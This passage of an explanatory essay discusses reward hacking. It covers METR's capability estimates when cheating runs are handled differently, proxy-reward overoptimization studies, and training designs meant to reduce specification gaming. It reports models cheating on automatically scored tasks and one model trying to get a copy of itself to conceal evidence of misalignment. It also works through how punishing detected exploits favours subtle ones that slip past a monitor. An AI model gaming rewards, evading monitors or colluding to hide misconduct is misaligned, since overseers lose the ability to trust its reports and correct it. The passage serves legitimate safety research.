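| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with an ability it did not demonstrate. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond others of its time.

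The post is weaker evidence about the model's aims. METR was testing capability, not alignment, and notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It also found the openness of the behaviour reassuring, because developers who detect and report such misconduct would probably also catch worse tendencies. This is the best objection to the premise that people won't notice in time. METR worries, however, that later models might learn to misbehave without being detected. The incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

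### How far the small results carry

Tien and colleagues used reward networks with two small hidden layers, simulated robots, and preferences computed from a formula, so their success rates shouldn't be applied to language models. The logical point that two rewards can agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere still applies, because it doesn't depend on the size of the network.

Scale could make proxies more or less of a problem. In the example about length, a reward model that measured quality better would rely less on length. If the variance of the measurement noise fell from 1 to 0.1, the weight on length would fall from 0.4 to about 0.06. An agent would then need to add 32 units of length, instead of five, to gain 2 points. So the outcome depends on whether reward models improve faster than the agents that optimise against them, which small experiments can't determine.

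*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also warns that its formulas may break down for models powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, which the models it tested were not. Chen and colleagues caution that success in their synthetic repair worlds isn't evidence that an agent is ready for real scientific or policy settings. The METR results come from commercial models, but the tasks were scored automatically, and METR thinks these tasks resemble the environments where models train for high scores. The results are therefore a poor guide to work that isn't scored automatically.

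### Which training conditions would matter

Varied environments help only if the reward in them follows the goal. Moving the coin in a small share of CoinRun levels helped because the reward stayed with the coin. If the help desk's agent trained at a hundred companies, some with vouchers and some without, but was always rewarded for its ratings, the variety would only make it better at judging when to offer vouchers. Checking in some cases whether the problem was really solved, and basing the reward on that, would teach it something different.

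Real interventions matter for the same reason. Someone has to change the suspected cause and measure the effect on the goal itself rather than on the proxy score. In the feeding task, a single comparison between a spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth and one 5 centimetres in front would contradict the learned reward. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting more preferences during training, so that the comparisons include behaviour the agent has discovered. They also tried penalising the robot for departing from the training data, but this made its performance worse.

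Punishing detected gaming is riskier. Suppose honest work earns 1 point, an obvious exploit earns 3 and a subtle one earns 2, and a monitor catches the obvious exploit 90% of the time and the subtle one 10%. If the agent earns nothing when caught, the obvious exploit earns 0.3 points on average, honest work 1 and the subtle exploit 1.8, so training would favour the subtle exploit. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then repairing them, instead of punishing the model.

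None of these studies varied an agent's causal knowledge and its reward separately. Researchers could do this in the repair worlds with a misleading control by training some copies of an agent on the reported yield and others on the real yield, and telling half of each group which control changes only the report. If both arguments are right, this information would raise the real yield for copies rewarded for real yield, and leave it unchanged or lower it for copies rewarded for reported yield.
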